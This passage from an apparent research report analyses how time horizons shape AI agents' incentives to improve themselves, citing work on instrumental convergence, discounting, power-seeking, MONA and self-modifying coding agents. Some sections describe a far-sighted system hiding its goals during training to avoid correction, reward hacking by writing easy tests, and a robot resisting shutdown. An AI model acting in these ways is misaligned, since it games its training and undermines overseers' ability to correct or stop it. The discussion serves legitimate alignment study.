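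He allowed several other exceptions. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may need little intelligence of its own. An agent might also have a goal that involves not knowing certain facts, or find that ignorance helps it make a credible commitment. His example from nature is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain. However long the animal lives after that, it has no more swimming to plan, so its remaining horizon for that ability, counted in uses, is zero.

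Bostrom's discussion of self-preservation began with an agent whose final goal "extends some way into the future". He attached no such condition about time to cognitive enhancement, which he expected many types of agent to pursue. But the only case in which he was confident that an agent would value it very highly was one where the agent's goals are "fairly unbounded" and it could become the first superintelligence and so shape the long-term future.

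An agent with a modest goal can still have a long horizon. Bostrom described an agent that wants only to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep using extra resources to check the count, and it would have no reason to stop if checking had no downside. If the goal instead had a time limit, so that the agent cared only whether 32 paperclips existed at noon, nothing it did after noon would help.

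Bostrom also considered discounting, but for technology and resources rather than cognition. A very high discount rate could stop even a superintelligence without rivals from developing a technology. A constant rate, however, gives an agent no reason to stop investing as time goes on. An agent today would place negligible value on both the gain from a space probe launched in 100 million years and the resources needed to launch it, because it discounts both by the same factor.

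### When an improvement pays for itself

Suppose an agent can spend two hours building a tool that saves it six minutes on every later task. If all tasks count equally, it recovers the two hours after 20 tasks. The table shows what happens if each task counts somewhat less than the one before.

| Fall in weight from one task to the next | Total saving if the tasks never end | Tasks needed to recover two hours |
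|---|---|---|
| None | Unlimited | 20 |
| 1% | 10 hours | 23 |
| 4% | 2.5 hours | 40 |
| 5% | 2 hours | Never |
| 10% | 1 hour | Never |

A discount rate of 1 percent delays the payback point by only three tasks. At 5 percent, the total savings approach two hours but never reach that amount. At 10 percent, an agent that will run forever gains only as much from the tool as an agent that doesn't discount and has ten tasks left. Knowing that an AI system will run for years therefore isn't enough to predict that it would build the tool.

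### How an agent's horizon changes with age

In the Ben-Porath model, people invest less in skills as they get older because the end of their career gets closer. An AI agent's horizon need not shrink. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes an ideal agent, AIXI, that can learn about any environment a computer could simulate and chooses actions to maximise total reward. Hutter called the horizon the only significant arbitrary choice in the model and considered several ways to set it.

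*General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) compares these rules using two measures. The effective horizon is the number of steps it takes to use up half of the weight the agent gives to its whole future. At a discount of 5 percent per step, it is 14 steps. The quasi-horizon is the weight of all remaining steps divided by the weight of the current one. It converts the future into an equivalent number of steps at full weight, so it directly solves the tool problem. If each step is a task, and the two hours count at the current task's weight, the tool is worth building when the quasi-horizon is above 20.

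| Rule | Quasi-horizon at task 10 | At task 50 | At task 90 | When to build the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime of 100 tasks | 91 | 51 | 11 | Up to task 80 |
| Constant discount of 1% | 100 | 100 | 100 | At any time |
| Constant discount of 10% | 10 | 10 | 10 | Never |
| Quadratic discount | 11 | 51 | 91 | From task 20 |

Only the fixed lifetime reproduces the human pattern of investing less in skills as time runs out. With a constant discount, the agent has the same reason to invest at every age, as in Ben-Porath's case with no end date. Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter note that a constant discount can also represent an agent with the same chance of dying at every step, which is how some economists model an uncertain lifespan.

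Under the quadratic rule, an agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age, the reverse of the human pattern. The rule gives task number k a weight of 1/(k(k+1)), so the second task counts a third as much as the first, but the 51st counts 96 percent as much as the 50th. As the agent ages, the tasks just ahead of it become more nearly equal in weight. It should therefore turn down the tool until it is older.

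Hutter saw some appeal in a horizon that grows with age, because nobody has to choose a time scale in advance. He added, as an impression he did not test, that people seem to plan for about as many years as they have already lived. This may describe a child or a student, but a 60-year-old who followed the rule would be planning to the age of 120.

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) reports simulations in which a growing horizon changed when an agent chose to collect distant rewards. But constant discounting is the most common rule, so quadratic discounting is better evidence of what is possible than of what developers are likely to build.

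### Agents that never stop preparing

A longer horizon can also lead an agent to invest so much that it never benefits. Hutter imagined an agent that earns 100 days off for ten days of work, or 10,000 days off for 100 days of work. Only the days off bring reward. An agent that will live for 110 days should work for ten days and then rest for 100. An agent that lives longer should work longer before it rests. If the agent has no end date and does not discount, it can always do better by working a little longer first, so it never rests and gets no reward. Hutter summed this up as "Immortal agents are lazy", although the agent in this example works forever.

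An agent can make a similar mistake even if it looks only one step ahead. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes an agent that counts only payoffs from the current step and the next. It can collect a single payoff, which is worth 1/2 if it acts now, 2/3 if it waits one step, 3/4 if it waits two, and so on. At the first step, it plans to wait and collect 2/3 at the second. At the second step, it can take the 3/4 into account, so it decides to wait again. It changes its plan this way at every step and never collects anything. If waiting meant working on its own abilities, the agent would improve itself indefinitely despite its short horizon.

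An agent with a fixed end date does not have this problem of endless delay, because its planning horizon does not move forward as time passes. A system that must finish by five o'clock has less and less reason to improve itself during the afternoon, while one that always plans an hour ahead has the same reason at four o'clock as at noon. Lattimore and Hutter remark that game programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead seldom run into serious trouble, presumably because few games reward endless delay.

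They also considered an agent that knows its horizon will change. If it expects to become short-sighted for a while, it may accept a loss now to commit its later self to the current plan. For example, it might build a tool early because it doubts it would do so later.

### What these models leave out

AIXI has unlimited computing power and uses it perfectly, so it could not gain anything by thinking better. Hutter's analysis therefore covers how much later rewards count, but not what an improvement in cognition would be worth. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Bill Hibbard argued that the standard equations for such agents cannot properly evaluate self-improvement. An agent would have to simulate what it would do with more computing power, and the simulation would run too slowly to keep up with events. He proposed that the agent learn an approximate model of itself, as it does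 of its surroundings, and use that model to predict the effects of an improvement.

A real agent could therefore misjudge an improvement even if it had the right horizon, and it might also have the wrong one. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) gives a formula for the most an agent can lose by discounting too steeply. If the agent discounts by 10 percent a step when 1 percent would be correct, the formula puts the maximum loss at 87 percent of the most it could have earned. The ability to self-modify does not change this maximum, since an impatient agent would judge each possible change by its own impatient standard.

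### Power and the discount factor

Other theorists have studied what agents would do if nobody knew their goals. Alexander Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), defines the power of a position as roughly how well an agent could expect to do from there if its goal were chosen at random. Positions that leave more options open tend to have more power. Turner showed that which actions gain the most power depends on the discount factor, the number by which an agent multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. For example, a discount of 1 percent a step is a discount factor of 0.99.

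Suppose an agent comes to a fork. The left path leads to three rooms, and the agent can choose one and stay there. The right path leads to a corridor, where the agent must spend one step, and then to ten rooms, where it has the same choice. Each room, and the corridor, has a random reward between 0 and 1, which the agent receives for every step it spends there. On average, the reward is 0.75 in the best of three rooms, about 0.91 in the best of ten, and 0.5 in the corridor. The left path offers more power to an agent that cares only about the next step, but the right path offers more when the discount factor is above about 0.61.

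The corridor is like a training course, which requires a sacrifice now and opens up more options later. But we can't draw conclusions about cognition from Turner's results alone, because the agents in them already choose perfectly. To apply the results, we would have to add a position in which the agent is more capable and can reach outcomes it couldn't reach before. The arithmetic of the fork would then apply, but we would still be assuming that real improvements resemble the corridor.

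The results also give no reason to think that an impatient agent would ignore power. Turner suggests that impatient agents might accumulate short-term power and patient ones long-term power. At the fork, even the agent that looks one step ahead prefers three rooms to one corridor. By analogy, an impatient agent might skip a slow self-improvement but still make a quick one.

With no discounting, an agent cannot expect any action to increase its power, since everything it could reach later already counts in full. A perfectly patient agent that turns right at the fork keeps access to ten rooms it would have lost by turning left, rather than gaining them. Similarly, an agent that could build a tool at any time already has most of the tool's value. It has to build the tool only if the opportunity might disappear or if it has work to do in the meantime.

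### How an AI agent differs from a worker

Suppose the agent that could build the tool has only ten tasks left and counts them all equally. The tool would take two hours to build and save one hour in total, so building it isn't worthwhile. A worker in the same position would have few ways around the problem, but an agent might have several.

| What changes | Savings that count | Cost | Worth building? |
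|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 hour | 2 hours | No |
| The tool takes five minutes to build | 1 hour | 5 minutes | Yes |
| 100 copies use it, and the agent counts all their work | 100 hours | 2 hours | Yes |
| 100 copies use it, but the agent counts only its own work | 1 hour | 2 hours | No |
| The tool is useful for 500 more tasks, but the objective ends after ten | 1 hour | 2 hours | No |
| The goal includes 50 tasks that a successor will do with the tool | 6 hours | 2 hours | Yes |
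| The agent arranges to run for 30 more tasks, which also count | 4 hours | 2 hours | Yes |

The most important difference between workers and agents may be how quickly an improvement becomes worthwhile. A degree takes years to complete and longer to earn back its cost. A script that takes five minutes to write and saves six on each task saves time overall from the first task, so even an agent whose goals don't extend beyond its current task has a reason to write it. This pushes agents to invest more than workers with a similarly short horizon, but only in improvements that need few resources. Retraining a large model takes much more time and hardware, and an agent may be unable to do it alone.

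Copying also favours investment. Each worker has to learn a skill for herself, whereas one copy of a program can build a tool and pass it to the rest. Bostrom imagined software agents that swap memories and download skills until it is hard to say where one agent ends and another begins. The relevant horizon would then be the tool's total number of uses across all the copies. But this requires the copy that builds the tool to have goals that include the other copies' work. If each copy's goals cover only its own tasks, each has a reason to wait for another to build the tool, and possibly none will.

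A system has less reason to improve itself when the gains would come after its objective ends. For example, a developer who plans to use a system for years would want it to build a tool that will be useful next month, but a system whose objective ends today has no reason to build it. The developer is like a firm that expects a worker to stay when she has already decided to leave. The developer can fund the improvement or reward the system for making it.

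Some goals concern a time after the agent has stopped. A system that will shut down tonight might still aim to increase the number of paperclips that exist next year, just as a parent cares about her children's lives after her own death. Such goals lengthen the agent's horizon. An improvement then has value if it survives in a successor or a shared library, or if it helps the agent make better arrangements in the hours that remain.

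Workers can prolong their careers to some extent by looking after their health, and an agent may be able to prolong its own running time. Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off, because it could then win no more games. An agent might also gain running time by improving itself, since Hutter observed that how long people are willing to run an agent often depends on the quality of its output. The extra time would make the next improvement more valuable, just as training and later retirement reinforce each other among workers. But if the agent's objective ends on a fixed date, extra running time doesn't make improvement more valuable, because work done after that date doesn't count.

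Other differences make investment less attractive. If developers replace a model every few months, a tool designed around its weaknesses soon becomes useless, much as a programming language does when employers abandon it. Bostrom thought that access to expert advice might make an agent's own intelligence unnecessary, and an agent that can call on a more capable system has such access. These differences could make an agent's motive to improve itself much stronger or much weaker than a worker's. Knowing how long the agent will run is not enough to tell which, because most of the rows in the table depend on what counts toward its objective.

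### Whether training produces goals that end with the episode

Developers choose the length of a training episode, but they do not directly choose how far ahead the agent looks. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith distinguishes goals that concern only the current episode from goals that reach beyond it. The argument for expecting the first kind is that training rewards only what happens within the episode. A system that spent two hours of a three-hour episode on a tool for next month would get less done and score worse, so training would tend to remove the habit.

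The reply is that a system whose goal has no time limit can earn the same reward as one whose goal is limited, as in the earlier example of a system rewarded for working programs. Carlsmith describes two ways a longer goal might arise. A system might acquire one because nothing in training limits its goal to what happens within the episode. Training might also produce a long-term goal because a system that has one has a reason to score well, so that developers do not change the goal, and training reinforces whatever leads to high scores.

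A far-sighted system might hold back during training to avoid being corrected. It would then invest only in improvements that pay off within the episode, as a short-sighted system would. The two would behave differently only later, when the far-sighted system believed it could invest without being corrected. Little long-term investment during training is therefore only weak evidence that a system has a short horizon.

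*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues more generally against inferring an agent's goal from its training objective. Researchers often describe reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, as producing agents whose goal is to maximise total reward. The paper calls this the Objective Satisfaction Assumption and points out that errors of approximation, estimation and optimisation prevent a model from satisfying its objective perfectly. It also argues that stronger optimisation for performance, generality and autonomy favours convergent goals, including capability improvement, and that developers should therefore limit how far they optimise general-purpose systems. The first argument does not establish the direction of the error, so a system trained on long episodes could turn out to be short-sighted, or one trained on short episodes far-sighted.

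### Training with a myopic objective

If far-sighted goals are a source of danger, developers could try to train systems that have no reason to plan ahead. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, proposes a way to do this without making the systems useless. It aims to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system gets a high reward by a strategy its developers would not want. For example, a system that writes both a program and its tests might write easy tests first so that its program will pass.

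In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action with the highest value of

reward now + expected later rewards

MONA removes the second term and replaces it with an overseer's judgement:

reward now + overseer's approval

The approval is an estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer can be a person, a model trained on human judgements or a prediction market, but the estimate must not depend on what actually happens after the action. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a system trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary one has an incentive to control all of them. In their example, the system no longer benefits from easy tests, because the reward they make possible arrives at a later step.

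In the example of the two-hour tool, this moves the decision about investment from the agent to the overseer. Building the tool takes two hours. If the overseer expects 50 more tasks, she might value it at five hours, and training would favour building it, but if she expects only ten, she would value it at one hour, and training would not. The agent would behave as though it had the overseer's horizon. Parents make a similar decision for their children when they choose how long to keep them at school.

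A myopic objective can still allow self-improvement. It removes the incentive only for improvements whose benefits the overseer does not foresee or does not want. It also applies to one step at a time, and a step can be long. Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending when the system receives a reward or a response from its environment that it could act on. If a step consisted of a week's work without either, the system would still have reason to make an improvement that helped within that week.

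The drawback of MONA is that a system will not learn strategies that are good for reasons nobody understands. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. No overseer would have approved it in advance. Improvements to an AI system's own cognition could be just as hard to judge, since people understand little of how such systems work, and the overseer would have to reject the useful ones along with the dangerous ones. In Farquhar and colleagues' small test settings, MONA prevented multi-step reward hacking that ordinary training caused, and approval based on rough foresight could still work well. They present the method as preparation for systems with strongly superhuman abilities and do not recommend it for today's systems, because they think the risks it guards against are still limited.

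Short-sighted training also doesn't guarantee a short-sighted system. Language models learn by predicting one word or part of a word at a time, yet they produce coherent paragraphs. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that if developers give a model a lasting character, it might pursue aims that this training did not reward. The system still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step. An agent that wanted approval for an improvement could exaggerate its benefits, and the overseer couldn't check the claim against observed results because the method rules out using them.

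### Critics of instrumental convergence

Some philosophers doubt that the original argument predicts much about what AI agents will do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims that Bostrom had joined. One is that certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. The other is that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue them. Thorstad accepts that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

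Thorstad mainly disputes the stronger claim that agents would pursue power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity. He argues that examples of AI systems learning the wrong goal come mostly from very simple systems and fall far short of this. He thinks more capable systems understand human values well enough to avoid crude mistakes. To illustrate this, he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, and it refused on moral grounds. One reply is that an answer in conversation is weak evidence of how a system would act during a long task with real opportunities.

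Self-improvement is also a much milder goal than world domination. An agent can make its code run faster without harming anyone, so a conscience that stops it from robbing a bank would not necessarily stop it from improving its code. Thorstad's distinction between what is useful to an agent and what the agent will pursue still applies, but for a different reason. An improvement can be useful for almost any goal and still not be worth making for an agent with few tasks left, so whether the agent pursues it also depends on its time horizon.

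Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original argument. He counts cognitive enhancement, along with acquiring information and resources, as a way for an agent to gain power. Earlier theorems, including Turner's, assumed that an agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards. Tarsney instead gives the agent preferences over final outcomes, with no discounting, and represents its situation as a tree of choices and chance events. He concludes that power is useful for most goals, but that we often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals.

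Spending time on self-improvement often gives an agent more of some things and less of others. An agent that first builds a tool may become able to finish a large project it otherwise couldn't, but miss a deadline it could have met by starting at once. If we don't know whether the agent cares about the project or the deadline, we can't predict whether it will build the tool.

Tarsney thinks predictions become more reliable when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, since that power would let it achieve almost any outcome. This is close to Bostrom's special case of an agent that might become the first superintelligence. Both arguments are strongest for an agent that could gain enormously from an improvement and will still be able to use it, or benefit from it, when the gains arrive. They support much weaker predictions about a system that has an afternoon's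 work to do and an objective that ends when the work does.

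## Measurements of horizon effects in AI systems

There is much less evidence about horizon effects in real AI systems than in human workers. Many studies compare the resources used to improve a system with the benefit from later use, but in most of them people decided whether to make the improvement. Such a study can show that an investment was worthwhile, but not that the model had any motive to make it. Evidence about motive has to come from models that choose how to use their own time, or from systems that choose which changes to make to their own code.

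### Language models on the Horizon Task

The closest comparison with people comes from the Horizon Task, the slot-machine game with either one or six free choices. Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave a written version to GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. People explore more when they have six choices than when they have one, but GPT-3 did not. It strongly favoured the machine it had seen more often, whether or not that made sense.

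GPT-3 still did slightly better than people, losing an average of 2.7 points by not picking the better machine, while people lost 3.2. The game offers little reward for looking ahead, so a player can score well while ignoring the number of choices left. A high score is therefore not evidence that a model takes the future into account.

The test may also have understated what GPT-3 could do. Binz and Schulz suggest that training to predict the next word made it repeat whichever option appeared most often in its prompt. They also set it to give its most likely answer every time, which limited random exploration.

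*Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) reports that newer models did more directed exploration when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. Some of these models, especially Gemini, behaved much like people when payouts were stable, but did almost no directed exploration when payouts kept changing. In the changing game, models explored more than people at the start and less towards the end. A horizon effect would produce this pattern, but so would a tendency to settle on one option over time. Researchers would have to compare games of different lengths to tell which it was.

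Other recent studies use the Horizon Task to test how well neural networks predict human choices. *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) uses data from 1,392 people, and *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tests Centaur, a language model meant to stand in for human participants. A horizon effect in a network that learned to copy people is not evidence about the network's own objective. There appears to be no published result showing whether the leading models of 2026 explore more when they have six choices to make than when they have one.

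### Deadlines and budgets

An agent can adjust to its remaining horizon only if it knows what that horizon is, and language models track time poorly. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), pairs of agents negotiated a job offer within four to six minutes. They nearly always reached a deal when the limit was instead a number of turns. With a time limit, they often did much better when told the time left at every turn than when told the limit only once. However, *AgentTime* (2026), a test of whether agents work for as long as users ask, notes that agents keep failing even with timestamps.

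More capable agents are not reliably better at judging their budgets. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five leading agents predict how much more of their budget they would need to finish a task. The correlation between an agent's capability and how well it judged its budget was only about 0.35.

In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied the number of web searches an agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro could make for each question. The questions required a lot of searching.

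| Search limit | Searches made | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.9 | 10.3% |
| 30 | 13.8 | 10.5% |
| 100 | 14.2 | 12.6% |
| 10, with the remaining budget on display | 8.5 | 12.8% |

Raising the search limit from 30 to 100 barely changed how much the agent searched. It often stopped because it judged its answer good enough or itself stuck, unaware that it had searches left. With a limit of 100, displaying the remaining budget raised accuracy from 12.6 to 14.6 percent. But the display came with advice on using the tools at different budget levels, so the agent may have been following that advice rather than planning for itself.

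Newer models also respond oddly to budgets. In one set of tasks in *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.4 needed to buy in-depth research, at a total cost of about 322 units, but did so in only 3 of 115 tasks when it had a budget of 644 units. In another set, where cheap evidence was enough, larger budgets led all three models tested to spend more. Gemini bought unnecessary research in 19 percent of these tasks with the largest budget, compared with 1 percent with the smallest.

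These tests measure spending rather than investment, because a search helps only with the current question. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) comes closer to a test of the horizon effect, since it gives a model the number of questions answered so far out of 500, the price of a search, and the total budget of $10,000. But that budget covers only 100 searches at $100 each, so having many questions left is a reason to search less now, whereas it would be a reason to spend more now on a tool that lasts.

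In the simulation *CEO-Bench* (2026), models run a company, make decisions with lasting effects, and try to end with as much cash as possible. When the researchers shortened the simulation from 500 days to 50, every model finished with no more cash than it started with. The final cash balance doesn't show whether the models kept paying for things that could not pay off within 50 days or simply ran the company badly.

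*Theory of Scene* (2026) reports a clearer response to an end date. Its agents shared a fishery for 120 rounds and knew when the game would end. Leaving fish in the water was an investment because the stock grew back and supported later catches. Agents using the paper's coordination method kept the stock full until near the end and then fished it out, which was the best strategy because leftover fish would be worthless. Agents using two other methods ran out of fish much earlier because they managed the stock poorly. An empty fishery is therefore evidence of a horizon effect only if the agents emptied it because the game was ending. Even then, the agents were investing in a shared resource rather than in their own skills.

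### Agents that choose between earning and training

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2025) describes the experiment most like Ben-Porath's model. In its simulated job market, AI-Work, language models spend each round either bidding for paid jobs or training in a skill. Each round of training closes a tenth of the gap between the agent's current skill and the maximum, so training has diminishing returns.

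The eight models differed widely in how often they trained over 100 rounds. Gemini 2.5 Flash trained in 13 percent of rounds, GPT-5 in 1.9 percent and Llama 4 Maverick in none. The two highest earners, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5, trained in fewer than 3 percent of rounds. The models also differed in how they priced their bids, so this doesn't show that training was a bad investment.

Agents trained more when it meant giving up less pay. In a simulated recession, when jobs were scarce and paid only $1, GPT-5 agents with an ordinary prompt increased their training from 2.3 to 14 percent of rounds. Those with a prompt that encouraged strategic planning went from 8.9 to 25.3 percent, and they wrote in their reasoning that the recession was a time to invest. Having less pay to give up may likewise have led German early retirees to take more computer courses.

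Agents also trained more when their pay depended on the quality of their work, and less when they could see the winning prices and undercut one another. Both responses were weaker and less consistent when Chiu and colleagues changed other rules of the market. Training also updated an agent's public reputation, so some agents may have trained to win more jobs rather than to become more skilled. The results show that a language model can respond to incentives to train. But the games used to compare models were all the same length, so they can't show whether a model would train less with fewer rounds ahead.

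### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies how far into the future an agent's goal extends and measures how this affects the agent's self-improvement. There also appears to be no published test of whether longer-term goals make agents do more of the other things instrumental convergence predicts, such as gathering resources.

AI-Work could test for a horizon effect with one small change, varying the number of rounds. Suppose an agent starts with half the maximum skill, always finds work and earns in proportion to its skill. Its first round of training raises its pay by a tenth, so it needs ten more rounds of work to recover the pay it gave up. The table shows how much training would maximise its total pay if it trained only at the start.

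| Rounds in the game | Best number of training rounds | Share of the game |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0% |
| 20 | 3 | 15% |
| 50 | 9 | 18% |
| 100 | 15 | 15% |

The best share of rounds to spend training is the same in a 20-round game as in a 100-round game, so researchers who recorded only that share could miss a large horizon effect. They would need to record how many rounds an agent trained and when, because an agent that spread 15 training rounds evenly over a long game would lose much of the benefit.

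A more realistic test would give a coding agent either 10 or 100 similar tasks and let it choose how to work. Researchers would measure how long it spent on scripts, notes and practice that could help with later tasks. They should not suggest building a tool, because the agent might then build one just to follow instructions. They should also keep the number of remaining tasks visible, so that they don't mistake losing count for indifference to the future.

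Several comparisons would help to explain the result:

- Two agents could both do 100 tasks, with one told that only the first ten count. If both invested equally, they would be responding to how long they run rather than to how far their objective reaches.
- Some tools could stop working after a few tasks. As in Becker's test with workers, a longer horizon should increase investment in durable tools more than in short-lived ones.
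- Some tools could be useful for the current task only. An agent that built more of these in long runs would be following a rule of thumb, as people may do when they explore for information they could get free.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) distinguishes an agent's time horizon from its preference for earlier or later outcomes. An experiment should vary the two separately, because impatience can cancel out the effect of a long horizon.

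Telling a model in writing which tasks count would mainly test whether it can plan towards a goal it is given. To learn about goals that come from training, researchers could train some copies of a model in short episodes and others in long ones, then give them all the same work with no stated end. They could also try to change the model's preferences directly. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) describes a pattern in a model's internal activity that distinguishes short-term from long-term answers. Adding this pattern while the model runs changes its advice about whether to take money now or later, but advice to a user about money may have little to do with how the model would plan its own work.

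### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

Some coding agents can edit their own code, including their tools and the steps they follow, while the underlying language model stays the same. An agent writes a modified version of itself, the system tests that version on programming problems, and the process repeats, producing a family tree of agents. Each time, the system must select which agent will produce the next version. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes one such system, which favours agents with high test scores.

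Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) argue in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that this rule is short-sighted, because an agent that solves many problems today may produce poor successors. Their system scores each agent by combining its test results with those of all its descendants. In this made-up example, the two rules favour different agents.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tests the agent passed | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
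| Tests its descendants passed | 20 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| Combined result | 26 of 60 (43%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

A rule based on present scores favours A, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine favours B. For each agent, it draws a random success rate from a range that fits the results so far, then picks the agent with the highest draw. This may not be the agent with the best combined result, since a new family may have taken too few tests to judge. The range narrows with more tests, so a promising but little-tested family still has a chance of being picked.

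The system also explores less as its computing budget runs out. It multiplies the test counts by the total budget divided by the remaining budget, so each result counts as two when half the budget is left and as ten when a tenth is left. This narrows the ranges and makes the system concentrate on families that have already done well. A person might similarly explore less as a game nears its end, but here the designers wrote the behavior into the rule.

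Wang and colleagues tested the rule by measuring how well each method's scores matched the best later performance among an agent's descendants. On a set of 60 problems, with more weight given to agents with more test results, the correlation was 0.78 for the Huxley-Gödel Machine, 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 0.44 for another system called SICA. Without the weighting, the correlations were much closer, at 0.51, 0.41 and 0.44 respectively. On a second set of problems, the Huxley-Gödel Machine led by a wide margin with or without the weighting.

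The agents themselves improved only modestly. All three systems started with an agent that solved 24 of the 60 problems (40 percent). The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 34 (56.7 percent), the Darwin Gödel Machine 32 (53.3 percent) and SICA 30 (50 percent), though SICA ran into repeated errors partway through. The Huxley-Gödel Machine also used less than half the processor time of the Darwin Gödel Machine, but it ran more steps in parallel and stopped testing weak agents sooner, so its long-term focus may explain only part of the difference. In a larger run on 500 problems, it raised an agent's score from 53.2 to 61.4 percent.

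Later systems have scored higher. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites one that reached 78.3 percent on the same 60 problems. That system used a different language model, so its higher score may not come from a better way of choosing which agents to develop.

These results show that a long-term view can help in choosing which self-modifications to build on, but the designers supplied that view. The agents changed their code because the system instructed them to, and a rule outside their code determined which agents continued. Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine also cannot edit the process that selects parents.

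The agents also gave up nothing by spending time on improvement, because Wang and colleagues counted only the final agent's performance. Their system is like a student who studies full time until a fixed graduation date and has no job to give up. The system's name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine, a theoretical system that changes its code only when it can prove that the change will bring more reward in the long run. In Schmidhuber's analysis, the Gödel Machine does face a trade-off, because it could spend the time it uses to search for a proof earning reward instead.

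*Hyperagents* (2026) describes agents that can also rewrite the procedure by which they propose and apply improvements. This leaves more of the investment decision to the agents. To find out whether such an agent has a horizon effect of its own, researchers would need to let it choose between improving that procedure and doing work that counts towards its goal.

### Preparing for later questions

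A language model is usually idle until a user asks something. In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) used this time to have models study a document or the opening of a maths problem and write down facts and calculations that might help answer a later question. On two sets of maths problems, models that consulted these notes reached the same accuracy with about a fifth as much computing after the question arrived.

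That figure excludes the cost of preparing the notes, which must save enough later work to justify it. The average total cost per question fell by a factor of up to 2.5 when there were ten questions about the same material, but preparation was less worthwhile when there were fewer.

The result also depends on the assumption by Lin, Snell and colleagues that computing costs ten times as much while a user is waiting, because fast responses use hardware less efficiently. Suppose preparation takes 20,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) and cuts the work for each answer from 1,000 tokens to 200. If all tokens cost the same, preparation breaks even after 25 questions. If tokens cost ten times as much while the user waits, it saves money by the third question. At that tenfold price, these invented figures reproduce the reported 2.5-fold saving for ten questions. With equal prices,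 preparing for the same ten questions would more than double the cost.

Preparation worked best when the question was easy to predict from the material. It helped less when the model could spend plenty of time on each answer, and in some of those tests the model did slightly worse with preparation than without it. The researchers suggest that irrelevant notes may have distracted the model. Human training carries a similar risk, since a course is worth less if the worker's next job requires different skills.

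Agents can also save instructions and scripts for later tasks. *AgentEvolver* (2026) gives a formula for whether this pays:

Net saving = n(c₀ − c₁) − C

Here n is the number of later uses, c₀ and c₁ are the costs of each use before and after the improvement, and C is the cost of developing it. The same arithmetic applies to the 5,000 course. The paper doesn't calculate a payback point for its own agent, because the full development cost and the number of future uses were unknown.

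Agents can use far fewer tokens when they reuse saved skills. In *FlowEvo* (2026), an agent did 134 simulated household tasks and began reusing its saved skills after about ten tasks. It averaged 9,329 tokens per task, compared with about 30,000 or more for other methods. But the tasks were repetitive, and the agent ran a saved skill directly in three-quarters of them.

In *EvoClawBench* (Peng, Yin and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote skills for 100 tasks, each containing several similar problems, but the skills did not save enough to justify writing them. In one agent program, GPT-5.4 scored about 96 percent with or without the skills, so it had little room to improve. When it wrote skills before starting, writing them and doing the tasks together took nearly three times as many tokens as doing the tasks directly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score fell from 78 percent to below 5 percent with the skills.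 Agents used each skill in only one further attempt at its task, so skills that were not worth writing here might still be worth writing if used many times.

Whether a method for learning from earlier tasks is worth using also depends on the model. *AgentStream* (2026) tested several such methods. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, one method improved performance by 2.3 percent and cut costs by 36 percent. With GPT-5.4, only one method improved performance, by 3.2 percent, and using it cost nearly six times as much as working without it.

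Whether an investment is worthwhile can depend on which resource is measured. *Serve Now or Improve Later?* (2026) reports that building reusable tools cut the token cost of a busy system by about 74 percent but increased the time its processors were active by 86 percent. A company that pays by the token would build the tools, but one short of processors might not.

In Sleep-time Compute and EvoClawBench, researchers told the models when to prepare. The models did the work but did not decide whether it was worthwhile, so the results are poor evidence that they would have chosen to prepare on their own.

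### How long developers train a model

Developers face the same trade-off when they decide how large to make a language model and how long to train it. A smaller model takes less computation to run but needs more training data to match the quality of a larger one. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind worked out which combination of size and data reaches a given quality with the least training computation. Developers call this the Chinchilla rule, after a model built with it. The rule does not include the computation needed to run the model after training.

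Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added that cost. For a model with N parameters, the adjustable numbers that it learns, they approximate the total computing as

6N × training tokens + 2N × tokens processed in use

The cheapest combination of model size and training data that achieves the required quality depends on how many tokens the model is expected to process in use, which is the investment's horizon. The Chinchilla rule is close to the best choice when this number is small, but when it is large, developers should train a smaller model for longer.

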